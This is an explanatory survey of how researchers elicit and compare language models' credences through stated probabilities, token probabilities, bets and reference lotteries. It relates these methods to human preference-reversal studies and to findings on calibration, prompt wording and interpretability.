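# Training language models to give the same credence under every elicitation method

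## What a credence is and what it means for elicitation methods to agree

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow expects rain but would not be very surprised if it stayed dry. The idea comes from philosophy and decision theory, where it has long been linked to betting. Bruno de Finetti held that credences reduce to betting behaviour, while Frank Ramsey treated betting as a way to measure them.

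Researchers now apply the idea of credence to language models, which write text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A researcher can ask a model how likely a claim is, read the probabilities it assigns to particular words, or observe which bets it takes. These procedures are called elicitation methods, and they often give different numbers for the same model and the same claim. A user who sees "80%" in an answer may therefore be relying on a number that has little to do with how the model acts when it makes decisions. A model has elicitation-method invariance if it gives the same credence under every method.

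Some people don't accept that a language model has credences. In the satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica imagines a speaker whose audience objects to the word "beliefs" and then to every substitute, down to "pseudo-probability vectors". The speaker's best reply is that the beliefs people report also depend on how they are asked. The definitions below need only responses and a rule for turning them into numbers, so they don't require a model to believe things as people do.

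### Coherence, calibration and scores

Credences are coherent if they satisfy the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. This person has made a mistake however the die lands, because six is an even number.

Calibration, by contrast, depends on whether claims turn out to be true. A set of credences is calibrated if claims held at 0.70 are true 70% of the time, and likewise for other values. Calibrated credences can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

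Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80, and another 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

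AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged, even though a well-calibrated model would no longer be calibrated.

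A proper scoring rule rewards probability reports so that the expected reward is highest when the report equals the forecaster's credence. The best-known example gives a reward of 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster with a credence of 0.8 who reports 0.8 expects a reward of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. Reporting either 1.0 or 0.6 lowers the expected reward to 0.80. Without the square, the rule would not be proper. If the reward were 1 − |r − y|, the same forecaster would expect 0.68 from reporting 0.8 and 0.80 from reporting 1.0, and so would have an incentive to exaggerate.

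### Four ways to read a credence

Four methods of eliciting one model's credence that Lake Baikal holds more water than North America's five Great Lakes combined might give 0.80, 0.93, 0.49 and 0.70. These numbers are invented to show how the methods work and how much their results can differ.

The stated probability is the number the model writes when asked for one. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), the prompt gives the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs. The researchers issue it five times in a separate context and average the answers. For the Baikal claim, the five answers might be 0.80, 0.75, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.80. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) lists the advantages of asking directly: it works without access to the model's internals, and the model can reason before giving a number. However, the number varies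 from sample to sample.

To read a token probability, the researcher gives the model a claim, asks whether it is true or false, and looks at the model's output distribution, the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the model assigns 0.837 to "True" and 0.063 to "False", with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.837 by the sum of the "True" and "False" probabilities gives a credence of 0.93. In a review cited by *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Steyvers and Peters identify a persistent gap between the confidence recoverable from token probabilities and the confidence models express in words.

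Bets replace questions about probability with decisions. The researcher offers the model a choice between a sure number of points and a ticket that pays 100 points if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the model keeps the ticket when the alternative is 48 points but gives it up for 50, the ticket is worth about 49 points to the model, and dividing by the prize gives a credence of 0.49. The researcher can also fix the sure amount and vary the prize. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* sets the sure amount at 100 and the prize at 100 divided by a threshold, so a threshold of 0.80 gives a prize of 125, which is worth gambling for only if the credence exceeds 0.80. The same threshold can also be presented as an insurance premium or the price of a contract. In a pairwise bet, there is no sure amount, and the model chooses which of two claims to bet on for the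 same prize. One such choice shows only which claim has the higher credence. Getting a number requires many choices among many claims and a rule for placing the claims on a common scale.

A reference lottery has a known chance of winning and is offered as an alternative to a bet on the claim with the same prize. The researcher varies the chance until the model is indifferent between the two, and that chance is the matching probability. If the model prefers the Baikal bet to a lottery with a 65% chance, prefers a lottery with a 75% chance to the bet, and switches at 70%, its matching probability is 70%. Let c be the credence, p the lottery chance, and u the value the model puts on an outcome. The bet is worth c·u(prize) + (1 − c)·u(nothing), and the lottery is worth p·u(prize) + (1 − p)·u(nothing). As long as the model prefers the prize to nothing, the bet is worth more exactly when c is greater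 than p, however much the model values the prize.

### What agreement requires

For a claim x, each method i produces some response, which may be a written number, a pair of token probabilities or a string of choices. A mapping turns that response into a reading m_i(x) between 0 and 1. A model has elicitation-method invariance over a set of claims and methods if, for every claim x and every two methods i and j, with the same evidence in the prompt,

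|m_i(x) − m_j(x)| ≤ ε_ij(x),

where ε_ij(x) is the largest difference that sampling noise would plausibly produce. In the Baikal example the five stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.05, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.022. The stated probability and the token probability differ by 0.13, nearly six times that. Token probabilities have some noise of their own, since *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports small variations between runs of one prompt through OpenAI's interface even with random sampling turned off, but it would have to be large to close such a gap.

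The definition compares readings, and every reading depends on its mapping. The mapping is an assumption, different for each method:

| Method | Reading (invented) | What the mapping assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.80 | The model uses "80%" as a forecaster would |
| Token probability | 0.93 | The chance of writing "True" tracks confidence in the claim, and no habit of agreeing with the prompt inflates it |
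| Bets against a sure amount | 0.49 | 100 points are worth exactly twice as much as 50 |
| Reference lottery | 0.70 | The model takes the stated chance at face value and neither likes nor dislikes lotteries as such |

Suppose the model is risk-averse and values points by their square root. If its credence is 0.70, the ticket for 100 points is worth 0.70 × 10 = 7 to it, the same as a sure 49 points. The model will therefore trade the ticket for 49 points, and a researcher who assumes that every point is worth the same to the model will infer a credence of 0.49. If the same model is offered reference lotteries instead, it will switch at 0.70. The two methods give readings 0.21 apart, even though the model's credence is the same.

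Such a mapping could explain away any disagreement if the researcher were free to choose a new one for each claim, and invariance would then be an empty property. The researcher therefore has to fix the mapping beforehand and apply it to every claim. The researcher also should not fit each mapping to data on which claims turned out true, at least not without disclosing it, because the corrected readings would then agree partly because of those data.

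*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) draws a related distinction between the probability a method elicits and the subjective probability that would explain the model's choices. It tests whether a nearly rational decision-maker could actually believe the elicited probabilities and still act as the model does. This test is stricter and more practical than checking whether two numbers match. When the elicited probabilities fail it, researchers call the mismatch a belief–action gap.

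Invariance is also distinct from calibration and coherence, and any one of the three can hold while the other two fail. For example, a model that gives every claim a credence of 0.90 by all four methods is perfectly invariant. It is incoherent, because it gives 0.90 to both a claim and its negation, and those credences must sum to 1. It is also badly calibrated on a list of such pairs, because exactly half the claims are true.

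Suppose a model states a probability of 0.70 for each of 100 claims, 70 of which are true, while its token probability is 1 for the true claims and 0 for the false ones. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, yet they differ on every claim. If the list includes "Baikal is the deepest lake in the world" and "Tanganyika is the deepest lake in the world", the stated probabilities are also incoherent, because at most one of these claims is true and their probabilities sum to 1.40.

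Coherence can likewise hold without agreement or calibration. A model might state a credence of 0.80 for rain and 0.20 for no rain, while its bets imply 0.49 and 0.51. Each pair sums to 1, so neither method shows incoherence by itself, but the two methods disagree. If it rains on 10% of such days, both are also poorly calibrated.

### Preference reversals in people

Psychologists found the same problem in people half a century ago. Theories of rational choice assume that a preference between two options does not depend on how someone measures it. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, calls this procedure invariance. He distinguishes it from description invariance, which requires that rewording the options not change the preference. He compares procedure invariance to weighing two objects, where the heavier one is the same whether you compare them on a pan balance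 or weigh each one separately on a sliding scale.

People's preferences between gambles often change with the method used to elicit them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values, one fairly safe and the other a long shot. In a typical pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

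Those stakes were imaginary, but the effect persisted with real ones. In another experiment, 14 students received long individual instruction, gave each answer three times, and played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. Six of them priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more sometimes did. One participant, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but asked 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot.

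The paper used a small model to test whether carelessness could explain these reversals, which matters for the phrase "up to sampling noise". The model assumes that each person has one true preference, that a share p of these preferences favour the safe bet, and that people slip at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under these assumptions, the observed frequencies determine p(1 − p), which came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, the value it reaches at p = 0.5. Even at that value of p, slips should produce as many reversals in one direction as in the other. In the first experiment, 42.5% of the responses combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and 3.1% did the opposite.

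Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people approach the two tasks differently. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the bet's other features, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that we should be suspicious of subjective probabilities inferred from bids or choices, because the inferences are likely to change with the kind of response. The same concern applies to any attempt to infer credences from behaviour.

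The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted even when they changed the incentives, allowed participants to declare indifference and controlled for the order of tasks.

A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that pricing and choosing give different answers. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a sure sum of money as a third option. Someone might choose the safe bet over the long shot, but price the safe bet at 4 dollars and the long shot at 6. If they then take 5 dollars over the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot by the standard of their own choices. If they instead prefer the long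 shot to the 5 dollars, and the 5 dollars to the safe bet, their choices form a circle. According to Slovic, only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals. So most people who reversed made consistent choices, but the prices they gave didn't match those choices.

The researchers attributed the overpricing to compatibility between question and answer. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, so people give payoffs more weight when they set prices. When the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. That is a substantial drop, but more than half of the reversals remained and need another explanation.

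The effect also occurs without gambling. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe an experiment about a polluted beach, with a full clean-up for $750,000 a year or a partial one for $250,000. Of the people who chose between the two programmes, 48% took the full clean-up. Others filled in a missing value to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases. When people choose, they seem to favour whichever attribute they think most important. Elicitation methods for language models divide along similar lines, since pairwise bets require a choice and stated probabilities require a number.

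### Discovering a credence or building one

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences, and their beliefs too, as they answer. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. If the last umpire is right about credences, there was no number until someone asked, so the four Baikal readings are not distorted views of a single number.

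The evidence from people does not require that conclusion. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain preference reversals with a single set of underlying preferences and noise that grows with the difficulty of a comparison. Long shots are hard to compare with sums of money, and when people struggle to choose a bet's price from a list, their valuations drift towards the middle of the list. Lichtenstein and Slovic's test does not rule out this account, because it excluded only errors that occur at the same rate for every bet. The account also predicts that the aggregate reversals will disappear when participants value lotteries in probabilities instead of money, and Shubatt and Yang confirmed this. The same dispute is open for language models, and there is some evidence for an underlying number. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single stated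 probability from the best models achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many answers.

People can also learn to be consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the participants who had reversed. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and two refused to change anything. The other three gave way only when the experimenter explained how to turn them into a money pump. The experimenter could sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that bet back at their own lower price, and start again. A language model that sold the Baikal ticket at 49 points and bought it back at its stated 80 would lose 31 points a round in the same way. Slovic also reports that later experimenters eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the consistent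 answers don't show whether those participants had worked out what the bets were worth to them or had only learned to avoid the penalties.

Developers could train a language model for agreement between elicitation methods or only measure it. The case for training is that people act on stated probabilities, and a model that states 0.80 but bets as if the figure were 0.49 will mislead them. The case for only measuring is that disagreement shows that at least one reading or mapping is wrong, and training can remove the disagreement without correcting the error. Agreement also leaves the choice of number open. The Baikal claim is true, but a model that gave it 0.49 by every method would satisfy the definition as well as one that gave it 0.93. Slovic quotes a recommendation that designers of surveys of environmental values work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects". Developers who train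 for agreement are in the architects' position, and they need some reason beyond the agreement itself to choose one number over another.

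## Stated probabilities against token probabilities

Reading a language model's credence from either a stated probability or a token probability takes only a prompt or two. In the Baikal example, the stated probability was 0.80 and the token probability was 0.93. Researchers have compared the two for years and reached opposite conclusions about which is better calibrated, partly because "token probability" refers to several calculations that can give very different numbers for the same answer.

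### How researchers compute the readings

Researchers often get stated probabilities with a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The prompt asks for a short guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is correct. The model writes the guess on one line and the probability on the next, and a program extracts the number. If the model ignores the format, there may be no number to extract, and researchers usually drop the question.

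To score a whole answer by its token probabilities, the researcher starts with the probability of each token given all the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. Long answers tend to get low products because they have more factors, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the length-normalized likelihood is

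(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler calculation. The model answers with a letter, and the researcher divides the probability of that letter by the total probability of all the option letters.

A model can also judge an answer it has already given. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had models propose answers, then asked whether each answer was true and read the probability of the word "True", which they called P(True). P(True) improved when the model saw many of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. The 0.93 in the Baikal example is the same kind of reading, because it came from the probabilities of "True" and "False".

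Researchers can also ask the same question several times, with random sampling, and count how often the answers agree. This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and values below 1 make the likelier answers even more likely. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.40, sampling at 0.7 produces A about 64% of the time, so agreement depends on the temperature as well as the model.

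### The probability of a string and the probability that it is true

Suppose someone asks a model which lake holds the most fresh water. The model has a credence of 0.70 in Baikal and 0.30 in Superior. It can write the first answer in three ways and the second in only one. In this invented example, "Baikal" and "Siberia's" take two tokens each, and every other word takes one.

| Answer | Probability of producing this string | Length-normalized likelihood | Credence that it is correct |
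|---|---|---|---|
| "Lake Baikal" | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| "Baikal" | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| "Siberia's Lake Baikal" | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| "Lake Superior" | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The string probabilities add up to 1 because the model writes only one of the four answers, so the three wordings of "Baikal" split 0.70 between them. The credence for each wording can still be 0.70, because the three are all correct or all incorrect together. A model can therefore state 0.70 for "Lake Baikal" and have a string probability of 0.28 for it without contradicting itself.

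Length normalization doesn't solve the problem, because the wording the model is least likely to produce, "Siberia's Lake Baikal", gets the highest score. Once the model has written "Siberia", the remaining tokens are almost certain, and they raise the average. Some researchers use only the first token's probability, but here "Lake" has a probability of 0.58 and begins both a correct answer and a wrong one.

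The most probable string is "Lake Superior", even though the model puts more than twice as much probability on Baikal in total. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem after the way different wordings, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. They corrected for it by reweighting each option by how likely it was in that kind of task to begin with.

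Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition between wordings cannot change which answer ranks first if the total probability of strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options in the lake question are "Lake Baikal" and "Lake Superior", the other strings have a total probability of 0.42 and the gap is only 0.02, so the condition fails. A prompt that makes the model answer A or B would usually satisfy it. Even when the condition holds, the probability of the top answer can still be too low.

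Sampling agreement has the same problem unless the researcher groups answers by meaning. In 100 samples at a temperature of 1, "Lake Baikal" would appear about 28 times, but the three wordings together would appear about 70 times. Grouping gives the right figure here only because we assumed the model gives each answer at a rate equal to its credence. A model with a credence of 0.70 in Baikal could instead give that answer every time, as its best guess, and its sampling agreement would then be 1.

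String probabilities can also be too high. If someone asks a model to guess a hidden number from 1 to 10, the model might write "7" nine times out of ten. The guess would still have only a 10% chance of being right, and the model could say so without contradicting itself.

In translation, a low token probability often means only that the model had a good synonym available, because most sentences have many good translations. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) studied translations from English into five languages by two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, in which human annotators had already marked the errors. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model how confident it was in each word, without telling it that the translation was its own. The rank correlation between these stated confidences and the token probabilities averaged only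 0.13 for Aya and 0.16 for Llama, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two measures were about equally good at finding the errors, and neither was very good.

### One answer scored after different prompts

Even for one fixed string, the token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Qwen families. They used four sets of factual questions, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set, each with 734 to 1,155 questions.

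Kim and Kang first had each model answer every question using the prompt from Tian and colleagues, which produced a guess and a stated probability. They then held fixed the guess, the stated probability and the judgement of whether the guess was correct. They changed only the text placed before the guess when they computed its length-normalized likelihood. In the first version, this text was the bare question followed by "Answer:". In the second, "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply. The third used the full confidence prompt, with the guess where the model had originally written it.

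| Reading | Mean ECE (lower is better) | Mean AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" moved to the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, full confidence prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

After the bare question, the stated probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probability did, but after the confidence prompt, the token probability was better. The token probability's AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, from 0.568 to 0.757 on average. Rescaling alone could not have caused this rise, so the new text must have changed which answers had the highest token probabilities.

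The average ECE barely moved because increases in some combinations cancelled decreases in others, so Kim and Kang measured the gap between the ECE of the stated probability and that of the token probability. The size of this gap averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and switching to the confidence prompt changed the gap by 0.287 on average. The switch changed which probability was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations, and which had the better AUROC also in 8. These counts include only changes where the 95% intervals clearly favoured one probability before the switch and the other after it.

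The confidence prompt raised ECE in some combinations and lowered it in others because it raised the token probabilities overall, from an average of 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732. Token probabilities were below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the confidence prompt. High probabilities suit a model that gets most questions right, so the confidence prompt gave better-calibrated token probabilities in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

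Kim and Kang then added the parts of the confidence prompt one at a time to see which ones mattered. With only the question and a reply that began "Answer:", the token AUROC was 0.549. Starting the reply with "Guess:" instead raised it to 0.611, an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.719, and the rest of the output template raised it to 0.759. Adding the request for a probability shifted the level of the scores but left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.757. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, but the short-answer instruction made the largest difference in both orders they tried.

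One plausible explanation is that a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence. The probability of a two-word answer then depends heavily on how likely the model is to be brief, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. The multiple-choice results partly support this explanation. Even the bare prompt in that setting asked for only a letter, and the ECE gap moved by no more than 0.057 for four of the five models. It still moved by 0.148 and 0.343 for the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, so brevity cannot be the whole explanation.

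A token probability also depends partly on which prompt produced the answer. Kim and Kang generated a second set of answers with the short-answer instruction and scored both sets in the same way. When the answers were scored after the bare question, the two sets' averages differed by only 0.008. When they were scored after the confidence prompt, the answers that prompt had produced averaged 0.187 higher than the other set. A single correction curve for all prompts can't remove such effects, because a curve fitted to scores from one prompt worked worse on scores from the other in every combination.

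The effect of the prompt was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in the five original models' base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In these base versions, the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. Kim and Kang did not test closed commercial models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

### Stated probabilities also depend on wording

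Models state different probabilities for different wordings of the same answer, though they shouldn't, because the wordings are all true or all false together. Kim and Kang gave models answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. For questions from the trivia set, they compared the dataset's main form of the correct answer with the first alternative name it listed. When the two forms differed, the main form's stated probability was 0.152 higher on average.

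The models were also more likely to use the main form themselves. It matched 77% of their correct answers, compared with 18% for the alternative. This suggests that a stated probability partly reflects how natural the wording is to the model, which is closer to string probability than to truth. The effect is large compared with the difference between right and wrong answers. Across all questions, the stated probability of a correct answer was only 0.056 higher than that of a plausible wrong answer from another model. On the trivia questions, when Kim and Kang used the alternative name for the correct answer, the wrong answer got a slightly higher probability.

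### Why the early comparisons disagreed

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the probabilities stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were usually better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities", often halving the expected calibration error (ECE). Xiong and colleagues, in a paper first released that year, found that agreement among sampled answers beat stated probabilities. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities did better on less common questions.

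These results conflict less than they seem to, because each group compared stated probabilities with a different measure. Kim and Kang found that the "conditional probability" of 2023 was the share of ten samples that gave an answer, since the token probabilities were unavailable. Xiong and colleagues also counted samples, but their prompt asked for a confidence along with each answer. Ni and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, after a prompt that also asked whether the model was certain. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies, and only 11 of the descriptions specified both the text before the scored answer and where the answer began.

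The comparison also depends on how the models were trained. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude had all been trained with human feedback, which earlier studies suggested harms the calibration of token probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training improved the calibration of stated confidence. It generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities and sampling agreement, though it made both better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A comparison that uses only instruction-trained models therefore favours stated probabilities on ECE.

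### Scales and round numbers

Models use very few of the available numbers when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

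Changing the scale should not change the credence. If the scale runs from 60 for no confidence to 100 for certainty, a model with a credence of 0.90 should write 96. If it writes 90, as it would on a scale from 0 to 100, the researcher will read its credence as (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75. Dai and Wang found that models did not adjust properly to this scale, and their answers stayed bunched near the top. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Even on a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up at least 58% of every model's answers, and up to 21% of answers fell clearly outside the permitted range.

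Using a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 slightly lowered the ECE of all six models. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.08 to 0.05. Dai and Wang suspect that models favour round numbers because these are common in their training text. In two open models, multiples of five had over 92% of the probability among the most likely number tokens on the 0–100 scale, and less than 70% on the 0–20 scale. When a model turns whatever internal signal it has into a stated probability, much of the signal's detail can disappear.

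This loss causes practical problems. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B classify the sentiment of texts and state its confidence. It stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half the time it stated 95%. Someone who discarded the least confident 23.6% of classifications would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, they would have to discard 39.7%, because the stated values allowed no threshold in between.

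Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail by calculating an expected value from the token probabilities of the digits. Suppose a model writes "95", but its first digit had a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 8, and its second digit had a 0.8 probability of being 5 and a 0.2 probability of being 0. The expected value is 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 91. This method increased the number of different values from eight to 630, and the person aiming for 98% accuracy would need to discard only 28.1% of classifications. Across four datasets, however, it left ECE almost unchanged and raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. The result is also a hybrid, because it is calculated from token probabilities but still estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

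Sampling agreement can be even coarser. With four samples, the share that gives the most common answer can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Merdjanovska and colleagues ranked five methods by how much accuracy improved as they discarded uncertain answers. Sampling agreement came first when they drew straight lines between the few available thresholds, and last when they used steps, which count only the thresholds a method has.

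Asking for several estimates instead of one also changes the result. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description and a hypothesis about it, and asked for the probability of the hypothesis before and after a new piece of information. Depending on the prompt, the models gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates. Averaging the five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers at the very ends of the scale in all 15 configurations tested, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations, the averaged probabilities also moved less in response to the new information. The scenarios had no known correct probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which format was more accurate.

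### Languages other than English

The gap between stated and token probabilities also depends on the language. Grimbly compared English with 16 African languages, using translations of the same multiple-choice questions. Across seven open models, token probabilities and stated probabilities had about the same ECE in English, but in the African languages the ECE was 0.429 for token probabilities and 0.561 for stated probabilities. The two prompts sometimes led a model to choose different answers, but the stated probabilities remained worse calibrated on questions where the answers matched.

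Token probabilities and stated probabilities were both worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the African languages than in English. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 for token probabilities and from 0.71 to 0.54 for stated probabilities, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It isn't clear that the models' confidence was itself less informative, because they also got only half as many questions right. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was about equal, the difference in AUROC for token probabilities almost disappeared. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, more than half of the difference remained. But the models still usually did worse on the African versions of those questions, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

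Recalibration could make the two readings look much more alike without making them more useful. Grimbly fitted a correction for each language, which reduced the ECE of token probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05 and that of stated probabilities to 0.04. But this kind of correction keeps answers ranked in the same order, so the stated probabilities still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

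Terranova and colleagues studied seven languages with more online text: English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They tested 23 model variants on multiple-choice questions and compared four measures of confidence. Option-letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among sampled answers. Hedging phrases such as "probably", which the researchers converted to probabilities using native speakers' judgements, ranked third, and stated numbers were the worst.

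The order changed when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing a letter. Mean token probability had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for hedging phrases. This fits the lake example, since a free answer, unlike a letter, can be worded in many ways. The prompt also affected option-letter probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.11 when the model gave only its answer and 0.28 when it also had to express its confidence in words.

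### Choosing which token probability to compare

"The token probability" can therefore mean several different measurements, so a requirement that it agree with the stated probability needs to specify which one. A full description gives the prompt, the exact answer scored, and the method for combining its tokens' probabilities. For sampling agreement, it also gives the temperature, the number of samples, and the rule for deciding whether two answers match. The stated probability also needs a fixed scale, format, and language.

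The choice of prompt depends on how the token probabilities will be used. Kim and Kang argue that no prompt is a neutral baseline. If a system uses token probabilities to decide whether to show its own answer, they recommend measuring them after the prompt that produced the answer. They found that the probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better after that prompt than after the question alone.

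To test whether a model gives the same credence under every elicitation method, it is better to compare its stated probability with P(True) than with the likelihood of the answer string. A difference between the stated probability and the string likelihood may arise only because the answer can be worded in several ways. P(True) and the stated probability both concern whether the answer is true, so a difference between them is harder to dismiss as the result of measuring different things. It could still arise because the model tends to say "True" or prefers round numbers.

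The choice of prompt matters even more when developers train one measure of credence to match another. In Kim and Kang's experiment, if stated probabilities had been trained to match the length-normalized likelihood, the average target for the same answers would have been 0.149 after the bare question or 0.732 after the confidence prompt.

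## Where a stated confidence comes from inside the model

When a stated probability and a token probability disagree, the model may have one confidence signal that one of the formats expresses badly, or it may have two different signals. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, so they study the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token of a text. The model computes these in a stack of layers, and each layer can use results from the layers below it at the current token and earlier tokens, but not later ones.

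### Confidence stored after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model works out the confidence it states. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The prompt showed the model a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model might evaluate the answer only when it has to choose a phrase, or it might do so straight away, store the result and retrieve it later.

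The researchers concentrated on the line break just after the answer. The instructions about confidence come later in the prompt, so they can't affect the activations there.

Steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations, can test for a stored confidence signal. The researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence on other questions, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, but the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

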